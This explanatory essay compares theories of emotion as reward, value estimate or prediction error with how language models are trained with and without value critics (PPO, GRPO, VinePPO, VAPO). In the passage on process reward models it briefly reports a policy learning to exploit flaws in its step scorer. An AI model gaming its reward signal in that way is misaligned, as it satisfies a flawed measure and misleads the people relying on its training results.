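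In *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* (2013), the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce, where a reward is anything an animal will work for and a punisher is anything it will escape or avoid. Praise produces happiness, and the sound of a fast-approaching bus produces fear. Rolls also includes sadness when an expected reward fails to come and relief when pain stops. Some of these emotions depend on more than the current reward, r. When an expected reward fails to come, r is 0, as it is at most moments of the day, and only the expectation makes the person sad. Fear of the bus also depends on an expectation, because the bus hasn't hit anyone yet. Rolls's definition therefore covers all three columns of the table. It sorts emotions by the events that cause them and doesn't identify them with one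 quantity.

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, does commit to one. All emotions, on this theory, are manifestations of the error

r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where a′ is the next action the agent chooses. A positive error is joy and a negative one distress. Hope and fear are the same errors when they arise from an imagined change rather than a real one. Broekens gives the example of his six-year-old son, who plays happily on some rocks and later looks into a deep ravine while his mother holds him. The rocks are more dangerous, but the mother is terrified at the ravine. She imagines the fall, which would make her situation enormously worse, and the boy doesn't imagine anything of the kind.

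Broekens has two good arguments against the other columns. Someone who had a million and just lost half of it owns the same amount as someone who had nothing and just won half a million, yet they feel opposite emotions. People also get used to good fortune. In a world full of rewards, value estimates would settle at a high level, while joy would fade. Broekens cites a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues in which lottery winners were no happier than other people.

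Later evidence on lotteries is more mixed. In 2020, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini published a study of a much larger group of winners in Sweden, which found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade but had a considerably smaller effect on happiness. This difference helps to separate the theories, because questions about life satisfaction may measure something closer to a value estimate, and questions about happiness something closer to recent prediction errors.

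The theory explains hope and fear less easily. Suppose a student has an 80 percent chance of passing an exam, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing 0. Her estimate is 0.8, so passing would produce a prediction error of +0.2 and failing an error of −0.8. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors cancel: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. This happens whenever the estimate is accurate, because an accurate estimate equals the average outcome. Whether she feels hope or fear must then depend on which result she imagines more often or more vividly. Broekens accepts something like this. Hours of safe walking on a mountain trail reduce the fear of falling, and picturing all the ways one could slip brings it back.

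Dread of an event that is sure to happen is harder to explain. Broekens holds that fear disappears once a person's estimates fully account for what is coming. But in 2006 Berns and colleagues gave people electric shocks after waits of known length, and found that some preferred a stronger shock soon to a weaker one later. They knew exactly what was coming, so there was no error to anticipate, but the value estimate was low throughout the wait. A forecast alone would not make the wait unpleasant, and discounting should make a later shock preferable. Those who chose the stronger shock acted as if the waiting itself hurt. Their dread followed the value estimate and also served as a punishment.

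In *Emotions as computations*, Emanuel and Eldar (2023) divide the emotions among three kinds of evaluation, of states, of actions and of uncertain prospects, rather than placing them all in a single column. They assign pleasure and pain to the evaluation of outcomes, and happiness and sadness to learning to predict them. Frustration and contentment inform a person's own actions, while anger and gratitude inform the actions of others. Desire, hope, fear and anxiety belong to planning. In the terms used here, pleasure on the beach would be close to r and happiness at the announcement close to an error. Frustration would be close to a negative advantage, as when someone in a traffic jam thinks of the train she could have taken. The division fits everyday experience better than any single formula, but the scheme as a whole is harder to refute, because an experiment that contradicts one of these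 pairings does not contradict the others.

### Happiness in a gambling game

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) tested which quantity people's reports of happiness follow. In a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. On average, their money grew from £20 to about £28.50, but their happiness did not grow with it. It went from 60 to 54 on a scale of 100, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

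The equation that best fitted the ratings was

Happinessₜ = w₀ + w₁ Σ λᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ λᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ λᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

with each sum running over all trials j up to the present one, t. CR is the certain reward if the person took it. If the person gambled, EV is the gamble's average payoff and RPE the prediction error, the actual payoff minus that average. The weights w differ between people. The forgetting factor λ (Rutledge and colleagues write γ, which stands for the discount factor here) averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8 percent of the effect of a pound won just now.

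All three weights were positive on average, and the weight for errors was larger than the weight for expected payoffs. A payoff of £0 can therefore lower or raise happiness, depending on the gamble. A gamble between £2 and nothing has an average payoff of £1, so getting nothing brings an error of −1 and changes happiness by w₂ − w₃, which is negative. A gamble between nothing and a loss of £2 has an average payoff of −£1, so getting nothing brings an error of +1 and changes happiness by w₃ − w₂, which is positive.

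The team then put the game into a phone app, and data from 18,420 unpaid players showed the same pattern of weights. FORRT, which keeps records of replications, lists a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) that mostly confirmed the original findings.

Happiness did not depend on how much people had won, which is evidence that it does not track accumulated reward. That result does not rule out a value estimate, because winnings are past rewards and a value function predicts future ones. The stronger evidence against a value estimate is that happiness changed after each gamble. Winning £2 did not make the next gamble any more generous, so the return still to come was the same after a win as after a loss. The experiment cannot separate a value estimate from a prediction error at the moment of choice. People were happier after choosing a gamble with a good average payoff,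 even if they never learned the result, and this could be either the higher estimate itself or the pleasant surprise of being offered a good gamble.

Players of the original game had nothing to learn. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used tasks in which people had to learn how likely each option was to pay, while the size of the prize varied independently. Happiness followed errors about the probability, which were useful for learning, but not errors about the amount, even though the amounts affected people's choices. This counts against equating happiness with the complete reward prediction error, and suggests that it is closer to the part of the error that is useful for learning.

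Two other findings complicate the equation. In *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (2021), Keren and colleagues found that early events influenced people's reported mood more than recent ones, in both healthy and depressed participants. A forgetting factor implies the opposite. The reward in the equation may also need to include more than a person's own money. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (2016), Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues found that people were less happy on average when they and a partner received unequal amounts, even when they received more than their partner.

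### Mood as momentum

If happiness is roughly a running average of recent errors, why would an animal need to keep one? Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that it speeds up learning when many things change together. A sunny spring makes every fruit tree in a valley more productive at once, but a learner with a separate estimate for each tree has to discover this tree by tree. In their model, mood m follows the recent errors and is then added to the next reward:

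m ← m + η[(r − v) − m]

v ← v + η[fm + r − v]

Here v is the estimate for the tree, η (eta) is the learning rate and f sets how strongly mood affects the perceived reward. Suppose an animal expects 10 fruits from every tree but now finds 15 on each, with η = 0.5, f = 1 and a neutral mood at the start. After the first tree, its estimate for that tree is 12.5 and its mood is 2.5. At the second tree, the good mood makes the fruit seem better than it is, so the animal's estimate for that tree rises to 13.75. Its estimate for the third rises to about 14.4. A learner without moods would estimate 12.5 for all three.

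In the same example, mood can also do harm. The animal's mood is now about 4.4. If the animal goes straight back to the third tree and finds 15 fruits again, its estimate jumps to about 16.9, more than any tree in the valley bears. Disappointments follow, its mood drops, and everything begins to look worse than it is. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this kind of cycle could produce the mood swings of bipolar disorder.

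One experiment provides causal evidence that mood affects how people value rewards. Participants learned which slot machines paid well, then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, then learned about a new set of machines with similar odds. In a final test, those who had won on the wheel preferred the machines they had played afterward, in a good mood, while those who had lost preferred the earlier ones. This happened only in people who had reported being emotionally unstable, with 28 in each group, so the effect may be small or absent in others. Where it does occur, mood changes what goes into the value estimate rather than being the estimate itself, as Sutskever suggested when he said that emotions modulate the value function.

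*Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding* (Brown, 2026) found a weaker effect of this kind. In the study, 56 people learned which of three options gave the best rewards, and each option came with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. The pictures changed how closely brain waves followed the prediction errors, but hardly affected what people chose.

### Feelings that reinforce choices

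Reward, prediction error and value estimate overlap, so evidence for one usually fits the others. For example, every theory predicts that people feel better when they receive more money. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) separated the theories by the pattern of effects each predicts. If feelings follow prediction errors, each extra dollar expected should lower them as much as each extra dollar received raises them. If feelings follow a comparison with what one could have had, each extra dollar from the rejected option should lower them by that same amount. If feelings follow reward alone, neither the expected amount nor the rejected option's payoff should affect them.

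In the first study, 101 people chose between pairs of pictures, saw the payoffs of both, and rated how they felt in general. All three theories explained part of the ratings. Prediction errors accounted for about half of the effects, comparisons with the rejected option for about a quarter, and reward for a little under a fifth. In the second study, 191 people rated how the picture or the result had made them feel. Reward accounted for about 70 percent of the effects and prediction errors for only 4 percent. The second study also used simpler payoffs and odds that drifted, so the change in wording may not fully explain the difference. Even so, prediction errors might have explained much less of the ratings in Rutledge's study if he had asked players how they felt about the prize.

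Parr and colleagues also tested whether feelings influence choice. In their third study, 421 people again learned about pictures, but each picture paid 5 cents, nothing or minus 5 cents, with the same odds for every picture. Before each choice, the screen showed a gain or loss of $2, which the player had an even chance of receiving instead of the picture's payoff. A player who gets 5 cents feels worse after missing a $2 gain than after escaping a $2 loss. Players tended to repeat choices that had felt better, even after accounting for the money they received, and feeling had a somewhat larger effect than money (0.51 against 0.29 on a common scale).

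So a feeling that is partly a prediction error can reinforce a choice, as a reward does. This would be a flaw in a standard learner, because the learner would come to prefer a picture that happened to appear beside a threatened loss. People seem to make this mistake, which resembles the one in Palminteri's experiment, where participants preferred an option because it had been the better of a bad pair.

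In studies published in 2021, Joseph Heffner, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues asked participants to predict how pleasant and how aroused they would feel when a partner divided some money, then to report how they felt after seeing the offer. The difference is an emotion prediction error. Across more than 1,000 people, these errors predicted who would punish an unfair partner better than errors about the money (reward errors) did. In a related experiment that recorded brain waves, an early wave varied with reward errors and a later one, the P3b, varied with emotion errors. Only the P3b predicted people's next choices.

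These results show that the brain treats a surprising feeling and a surprising payment differently. They also count against a simple version of Broekens's theory, in which a feeling is only a prediction error. If that were true, people who expected a low offer should predict feeling neutral when it came, because it would not surprise them. If they predict feeling bad, they must be thinking of a reward or a value, or misunderstanding their own emotions.

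### What a single number leaves out

In the online commentary on Sutskever's interview mentioned earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it makes sense to see emotions as value functions but objects that they contain more information than a single number. For instance, they can point people to something they have missed. He adds that emotions also serve as rewards for training, which the results of Parr and colleagues support.

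Fear and anger are the standard example. They can be equally unpleasant, but fear inclines people to retreat and anger to attack. *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting* also classes anger as an emotion of certainty and fear as one of uncertainty. In 2001, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically, while angry people judged them optimistically, much as happy people did. If a negative emotion simply lowered a value estimate, both fearful and angry people should have become more pessimistic.

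Appraisal theory attributes such differences to the judgments that produce an emotion. A person judges whether an event matters, whether it helps or hinders her goals, who caused it and whether she can cope with it. A driver who scrapes her car may be angry if someone else parked badly, guilty if she was looking at her phone, and merely annoyed if the road was icy, though the repair costs the same. Broekens matches several of these judgments to parts of a reinforcement learner, with help or hindrance as the prediction error, but makes an exception for judgments about responsibility and social norms, which distinguish the driver's anger from her guilt.

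Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that emotions also vary with the reward, and that the same touch on the arm can produce very different emotions depending on who does the touching. The emotion also depends on whether the person can act, so losing an expected reward may cause anger in someone who can still do something about it and sadness in someone who cannot.

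Emotions also do things that a forecast alone does not. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* gives the example of a person who sees a bear. Their heart speeds up before they have decided whether to fight or run, because the body will need the blood either way. Fear also narrows attention to the threat. Other people can read emotions too. Broekens suggests that an angry face conveys a negative prediction error to the person responsible, making them less likely to repeat what they did, and that guilt is the same correction as felt by that person. This gives a value-like signal a social use, but the angry person has to work out whom to blame.

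The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that "fear" or "anger" names a single thing that could match a quantity such as reward. In her constructionist theory, the brain makes each emotion by interpreting sensations from the body using concepts learned largely from culture. A person may shout with a racing heart in one instance of anger and fall coldly silent in another. In 2018, Siegel, Barrett and colleagues combined about 200 studies of bodily responses and found no consistent pattern that would identify each emotion. The philosopher Christine Tappolet writes in *Foundations of Emotion* (2025) that the word "emotion" itself seems to cover a varied group of phenomena. If so, whether an emotion is a reward, a value estimate or a prediction error may depend on whether it is a startle, a grudge or a month of looking forward to a holiday.

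The neuroscientist Kent Berridge divides the judgment that something is good into liking, the pleasure of having a reward, and wanting, the pull toward it. In experiments from the late 1980s and the 1990s, Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' forebrains. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when given sugar water by mouth. Apparently, they liked the sugar as much as before but no longer wanted it.

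In reinforcement learning terms, liking resembles the reward and wanting resembles a value. The two can differ, but a learned value should follow the reward and change only with experience. In 2013, Robinson and Berridge showed that wanting can change without new experience of the reward. Rats learned that a lever signaled a squirt of extremely salty water, and they avoided the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it. They had only ever found the salt disgusting, so a stored value estimate for the lever would still have been negative.

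### Valence, or several predictions at once

A defender of the value-function idea can concede most of this and claim only that an emotion's valence, its goodness or badness, plays the role of value. The rest of the emotion is then what the brain does with that value. This makes fear and anger less of a problem, because two situations can have the same value and call for different actions. Suppose that running from a mugger has an action value of −5 and fighting him −20, while confronting someone who has taken credit for your work has a value of −5 and keeping quiet −20. If the person takes the better action, both situations are worth −5, but the better action is to flee in the first and to confront in the second. Barrett's theory is also compatible with this reply, since she treats valence and arousal as basic features of experience from which people construct particular emotions.

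But most of the experiments measured valence, and people's ratings of it did not follow the value estimate alone. They also followed prediction errors, comparisons and rewards, in proportions that varied between studies. Limiting the idea to valence therefore avoids the problems raised by fear and anger, but not those raised by the findings of Rutledge and Parr.

The alternative is to keep several predictions. An agent can learn a separate value function for each kind of reward, all by the same temporal-difference rule, and combine them when it has to choose:

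V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + …

V₁ might predict food, V₂ injury and V₃ standing among other people, while the weights set how much each matters at the moment. Two prospects could then be equally bad in total but still differ, because one threatens the body and the other threatens reputation. This arrangement also explains the rats' behavior. If the lever predicts one unit of salt and the weight on salt is −1, the lever is worth −1. When the body runs short of salt and the weight changes to +1, the lever is immediately worth +1, without any relearning.

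Kishida and Sands (2021), in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, propose a two-part version in which separate brain systems learn about rewards and punishments. This version would distinguish a risky operation, with a possible benefit of +8 and a possible harm of −8, from an uneventful evening, although both sum to zero. A single sum cannot represent that someone facing the operation feels torn.

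The reply that emotions involve several predictions covers how emotions evaluate, but not their other effects, such as speeding up the heart or frightening a rival. Also, a theorist who can add another prediction for each emotion that does not fit can match almost any pattern of feelings, unless experiments like the one with the salt lever show that the brain keeps that prediction separately.

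## How language models are trained with and without a value function

Engineers can train the same language model with and without a value function and compare the results, whereas neuroscientists have to infer from recordings and behavior whether a brain has one. When companies began to train chatbots with reinforcement learning around 2022, the usual method included a learned value function, called a critic. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method without a critic, and many developers of reasoning models also stopped using one. Since then, several groups have tried to bring critics back.

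A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token. In math and programming, the model usually gets no reward until it finishes, when a checking program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Engineers normally don't discount rewards here (γ = 1), so the value of an unfinished answer is the chance that this model will finish it correctly.

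### One training step with a critic

The standard method with a critic is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model is the policy, and the critic is a second network, usually about as large, that outputs a single number instead of a next token. In each training step, the model answers a batch of questions and the program checks the answers. The critic estimates the value at every token, and the algorithm combines these estimates with the final scores to calculate an advantage for each token. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and corrects the critic.

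PPO usually calculates the advantage with a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Without discounting, it is

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ (delta) is the prediction error at token t. The setting λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, determines how much the later errors count.

Suppose a model solves a problem in four steps. It makes a mistake in the second, notices and corrects it in the third, and gives the right answer in the fourth. The critic starts with an estimate of 0.5:

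| Step | New estimate or reward | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06 | +0.5 |
| Makes a mistake | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.08 | +0.4 |
| Corrects the mistake | 0.7 | +0.5 | +0.65 | +0.8 |
| Gives the right answer | 1 (reward) | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

At λ = 0, each step's advantage is its own prediction error, so the mistake gets a negative advantage. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel out, leaving the final reward minus the estimate before the step. The mistake then gets a positive advantage because the final answer was correct. But if the critic is accurate, only one in five answers with this mistake will be correct, so on average its advantage is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.4, the same as at λ = 0. The model may need many answers to learn to avoid the mistake this way.

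A low λ therefore gives a steadier signal if the critic is right. If the critic wrongly rated the position after the mistake at 0.8, training at λ = 0 would encourage the mistake, and training on more answers would not help until the critic improved. Schulman and his colleagues considered this kind of bias more harmful than random variation, because variation shrinks with more data. They recommended a λ between the extremes.

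PPO also limits how far one batch can change the policy. At a common setting, once training on a batch has raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further does not improve the training objective for that batch.

### One training step without a critic

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a whole group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others:

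Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in answer i gets the same advantage, Aᵢ. Take a group of four answers with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. (Programs that use the sample version of the standard deviation get +1.5 and −0.5.)

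If the right answer is the four-step solution in the table, its mistake and its correction both get +1.73. A wrong answer that was correct until its last line gets −0.58 throughout. As with PPO at λ = 1, these errors in credit average out only over many answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. When half the group is right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1, but a single right answer among sixteen gets about +3.87. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

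GRPO still estimates the value of one state, the question before the model has written anything. The share of right answers in the group estimates the model's chance of success from that state, and subtracting it serves the same purpose as subtracting V(s). GRPO makes this estimate afresh each time the question comes up and doesn't store it. It has no estimates for the states between the question and the finished answer, and a feeling of being on the wrong track would have to come from such estimates.

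Models can learn a great deal without a value function. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with GRPO and rule-based rewards for correct answers and formatting. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training took 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers got longer, and it began to write "wait", recheck its work and try other approaches. So a model can learn to notice and leave a dead end without a critic, which agrees with Sutskever's remark that one can do everything without a value function, only more slowly. GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards remains common in research, for instance in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

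### Why DeepSeek dropped the critic

One reason was the memory that the critic takes up. With PPO, the computers have to hold the policy, an older copy of it that keeps training from drifting too far, and the critic. GRPO needs only the first two, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the critic's memory at 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, including the extra numbers that training has to store. At that rate of 16 bytes per parameter, a critic as large as R1, which has 671 billion parameters, would need more than 10 terabytes. GRPO loses some of this saving because it needs many answers to each question.

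The other reason was that half-finished reasoning is hard to judge. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel said that, according to the R1 paper, the space of possible trajectories is so wide that it may be hard to learn what a partial one is worth, and that a model writing code will often take a wrong approach, then go back and change something.

In comparing PPO and GRPO, DeepSeek's researchers write that a model producing a long chain of thought may later revise or contradict what it wrote at first, so the early part of a long answer is an even poorer guide to its final score. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a failed experiment with tree search, in which the computer explores many possible continuations and uses a value model to choose which to pursue. Tree search had worked for Go and chess, but the number of possible texts grows far faster than the number of possible games. When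 the researchers limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, it tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model precise enough to guide each step.

Patel's summary is fair but makes the paper sound more pessimistic than it is. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most PPO software, but came close to it at λ = 1. The researchers concluded that GRPO was more practical because training a critic and tuning λ take extra computation. They also wrote that their failure with tree search did not show that the method cannot produce good reasoning models.

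Sutskever called the worry a "lack of faith in deep learning". He offered no evidence in the interview, but part of DeepSeek's argument is weak. A critic only has to predict how often answers that begin a given way end well, and it can learn how often the model recovers from its mistakes. Revision causes a different problem, which is that it makes mistakes harder to detect. If the model repairs most of its mistakes, a mistake might lower its chance of success only from 0.60 to 0.57, and a critic whose estimates are typically off by 0.05 would often miss the drop.

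### How badly critics ranked the next step

Kazemnejad and his colleagues measured how accurate critics are. They trained two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. To find the true value of a partial answer, they had the model finish it 256 times and counted how often it succeeded. On MATH, the larger model's critic seldom came within 0.05 of the true value early in training, and later did so about 65 percent of the time. It sometimes mistook hopeless partial answers for good ones, and vice versa.

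The critic was even worse at ranking steps. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the one with the best real chance of success. For most of the training, it did hardly better than guessing, which would be right one time in five. Its errors also grew toward the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorized common openings and could not accurately value the more varied steps that came later.

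This critic looked well trained by the usual measure. Across the experiments, the critics' predictions explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in the results. A critic could probably achieve that largely by recognizing which questions are easy for the model. But for PPO, the critic has to identify which steps within one answer helped, which requires detecting much smaller differences. The researchers found that most steps barely changed the chance of success.

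They then kept PPO and replaced only the critic. Their method, VinePPO, has the model write nine continuations from each step and uses the share that succeed as the step's value. This is possible because a computer can return to any point in a text by feeding the text up to that point back into the model, whereas a robot that has fallen over can't return to the moment before it fell. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, and they picked the best of the five steps much more reliably than the critic did.

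VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both models on both sets of problems. Its training steps took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one, but the models needed far fewer steps. On MATH, the small model matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, and the large one in about two thirds. Since PPO and VinePPO differed only in their value estimates, this is good evidence that accurate values speed up learning, as Sutskever predicted.

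The method takes a lot of computation when answers are long. If a model generates a 30,000-token answer in 100 steps, an average of about 15,000 tokens remain after each step, so generating nine continuations from every step takes about 13.5 million tokens for a single answer. A good critic would make its estimates without generating any of these continuations.

### Why critics collapsed on long answers

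Researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance tried to repair the critic instead, in two papers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to write long chains of thought. With ordinary PPO, its answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to two practices that engineers had carried over from earlier uses of PPO.

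One practice was to start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. A reward model gives incomplete text low scores, which rise as an answer nears its end, whether the answer is right or wrong. When the model is used as a critic, these rising scores produce a long series of small positive prediction errors. Early tokens have more of these errors after them, so they get the most undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues found that this bias pushed the language model toward short answers, which destroyed the long reasoning it had already learned.

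The other habit was to train the critic with λ = 0.95. The final reward then has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the training target for a token 100 places earlier. In an answer of several thousand tokens, the critic's training target at nearly every token therefore depended mostly on its own later estimates, which were wrong at the start of training.

The researchers made two simple repairs to PPO. Before the main training, they kept the policy fixed, had it generate answers, and trained the critic on the outcomes of those answers. They also used λ = 1 for the critic throughout, so that it always learned from real outcomes, while the policy kept a lower λ. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 percent on the AIME, GRPO scored 35.8 percent, and the repaired version, VC-PPO, scored 41.9 percent. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 percent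 and GRPO 38.9 percent. VC-PPO's advantage was confined to mathematics, which made up most of the training data. On graduate-level science questions, VC-PPO scored 48.8 percent and GRPO 49.4 percent, and the two were nearly equal on programming contests.

Yuan and colleagues also varied λ for the policy while leaving the critic's at 1:

| λ for the policy | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
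| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

At λ = 1, the critic provides only a baseline to subtract from the final reward, much as the group mean does in GRPO, and the model did worse than with GRPO. It did better than with GRPO only when the advantage calculation also used the critic's estimates at later tokens. At λ = 0.95, a token's advantage depends mainly on how the critic's estimate changes over the next 20 tokens or so. This suggests that the improvement came from judging unfinished answers, which is what a value function is meant to do. DeepSeek, by contrast, had found that PPO did better at λ = 1 than at 0.95. Both results make sense if DeepSeek's critic was inaccurate, since a higher λ makes the policy less dependent on the critic.

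*VAPO* (2025), the second ByteDance paper, added a rule that adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the answer, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

An answer of 1,000 tokens gets a λ of 0.98, and one of 10,000 tokens gets 0.998. With a fixed λ, the final reward would hardly reach the early tokens of a very long answer. The researchers also made four changes that had nothing to do with the critic, and then removed each change in turn to see how much it mattered. These are the AIME 2024 scores for models that all started from the same 32-billion-parameter model:

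| Training method | Critic | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | yes | 5 |
| DeepSeek's GRPO | no | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved relative of GRPO | no | 50 |
| VAPO | yes | 60 |
| VAPO without training the critic beforehand | yes | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | yes | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to length | yes | 45 |

Preparing the critic made the largest difference, since without it the model collapsed almost as badly as with ordinary PPO. VAPO also needed only about 60 percent as many steps as DAPO to reach DAPO's score, and three repeated runs all peaked at scores of 60 or 61.

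The comparison with DAPO doesn't isolate the effect of the critic. VAPO took two of its four other changes from DAPO, but it also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that addition it scored 54, only four points above DAPO. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so four points is little more than one problem, though the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each. The comparison with DeepSeek's model is even less controlled, because DeepSeek did not publish its training questions. Together, the two papers show that a critic can work on long reasoning and that earlier failures had much to do with how engineers set it up. They are weaker evidence that a critic beats the best methods without one. According to the VAPO paper, another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained a critic with λ = 1 and only matched the methods without critics.

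### Scoring steps and judging answers

A process reward model scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, including Sutskever, trained one on about 800,000 human judgments of whether individual solution steps were correct. When the model picked the best of many solutions to each problem, it chose a correct one for 78 percent of a sample of MATH problems, compared with 72 percent for a model trained only on final results.

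A value function estimates how good the model's position is after a step, which is different from judging whether the step is correct. Restating the problem is correct but brings the model no closer to a solution, so the estimated value would stay the same. A wrong guess may also leave the value unchanged if the model always checks its guesses.

DeepSeek tried this approach too. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which every step gets its own reward, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later ones. By the time of R1, the company had decided against using step rewards for large-scale training. Its researchers reported that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too expensive to collect in bulk. They also found that the policy learned to exploit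 flaws in the scorer. They still thought process reward models were useful for choosing among finished answers or guiding a search. These problems concern scoring whether steps are correct, so they shouldn't count as further evidence against critics. A critic learns from how the answers turn out, so it needs no labels or definition of a step.

Some process reward models are much closer to value functions. In 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues labeled steps automatically by having a model continue from each step and checking whether it reached the right answer. A network trained on such labels predicts success, as a critic does, but for the policy that wrote the continuations rather than the one being trained. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Amrith Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step for how much it changed a separate solver's chance of success, so the reward measured an advantage. A very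 strong or very weak solver would succeed almost always or almost never, whichever step it started from, so its results would not show which steps had helped. With a solver of intermediate strength, the model needed five to six times fewer samples to learn than with rewards for final results alone.

Companies already use language models to judge answers, usually as a source of reward rather than as a value function, though Patel suggested to Sutskever that one could call such a judge a value function. A judge typically grades a finished answer, when there is nothing left to predict, and the grade serves as the reward. DeepSeek, for example, had language models compare answers with a known solution and used learned reward models to score helpfulness. If such a judge is wrong, the policy learns to satisfy the wrong standard, and nothing in the training corrects the judge. By contrast, training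 compares a critic's estimate with the actual result at the end of every answer. A judge could become a value function if it were shown a partial answer, asked how likely the model writing it was to finish it correctly, and trained on the outcome.

### Critics in 2026 and what the leading companies use

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a critic from a language model that writes a chain of thought about the partial answer before giving it a value. They argue that ordinary critics are hard to train partly because they have to produce a value without any intermediate reasoning. They also give their critic information that keeps its estimates in line with the policy as the policy improves, because a partial answer that a weak model can't complete correctly may be easy for a stronger one. They report that this critic estimates values and ranks options more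 accurately than ordinary critics and handles unfamiliar material better. They also report that training with it produces better models than training with an ordinary critic or without one. It needs more computation because it writes text for every estimate.

*V₀* (2026) takes up the easier part of the problem. It presents a general-purpose value model that works for any policy, but only at "state zero", before the answer begins. GRPO estimates the same quantity from the group mean. A good value model could remove the need to answer each question many times to gauge its difficulty, but an estimate made at state zero can't identify a mistake partway through an answer. Researchers still dispute how accurate critics are on partial answers. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, acknowledges VAPO's results but lists the fidelity of its value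 function and its ability to generalize among the open problems.

It is not publicly known how often the most capable models are trained with a critic. DeepSeek trained R1 without one and described the training in detail. Sutskever said that OpenAI's o1 was "ostensibly" trained from final scores alone, but he had left the company a few months before o1's release, and OpenAI did not publish the algorithm. The clearest evidence of a company using a critic for long reasoning comes from ByteDance, where Yuan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that they had used VC-PPO on an internal model, which scored 74 on the AIME. ByteDance had therefore already used a value function by November 2025, when Sutskever said he expected people to use them in future, "if not already".

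## Whether value functions would solve learning on long tasks

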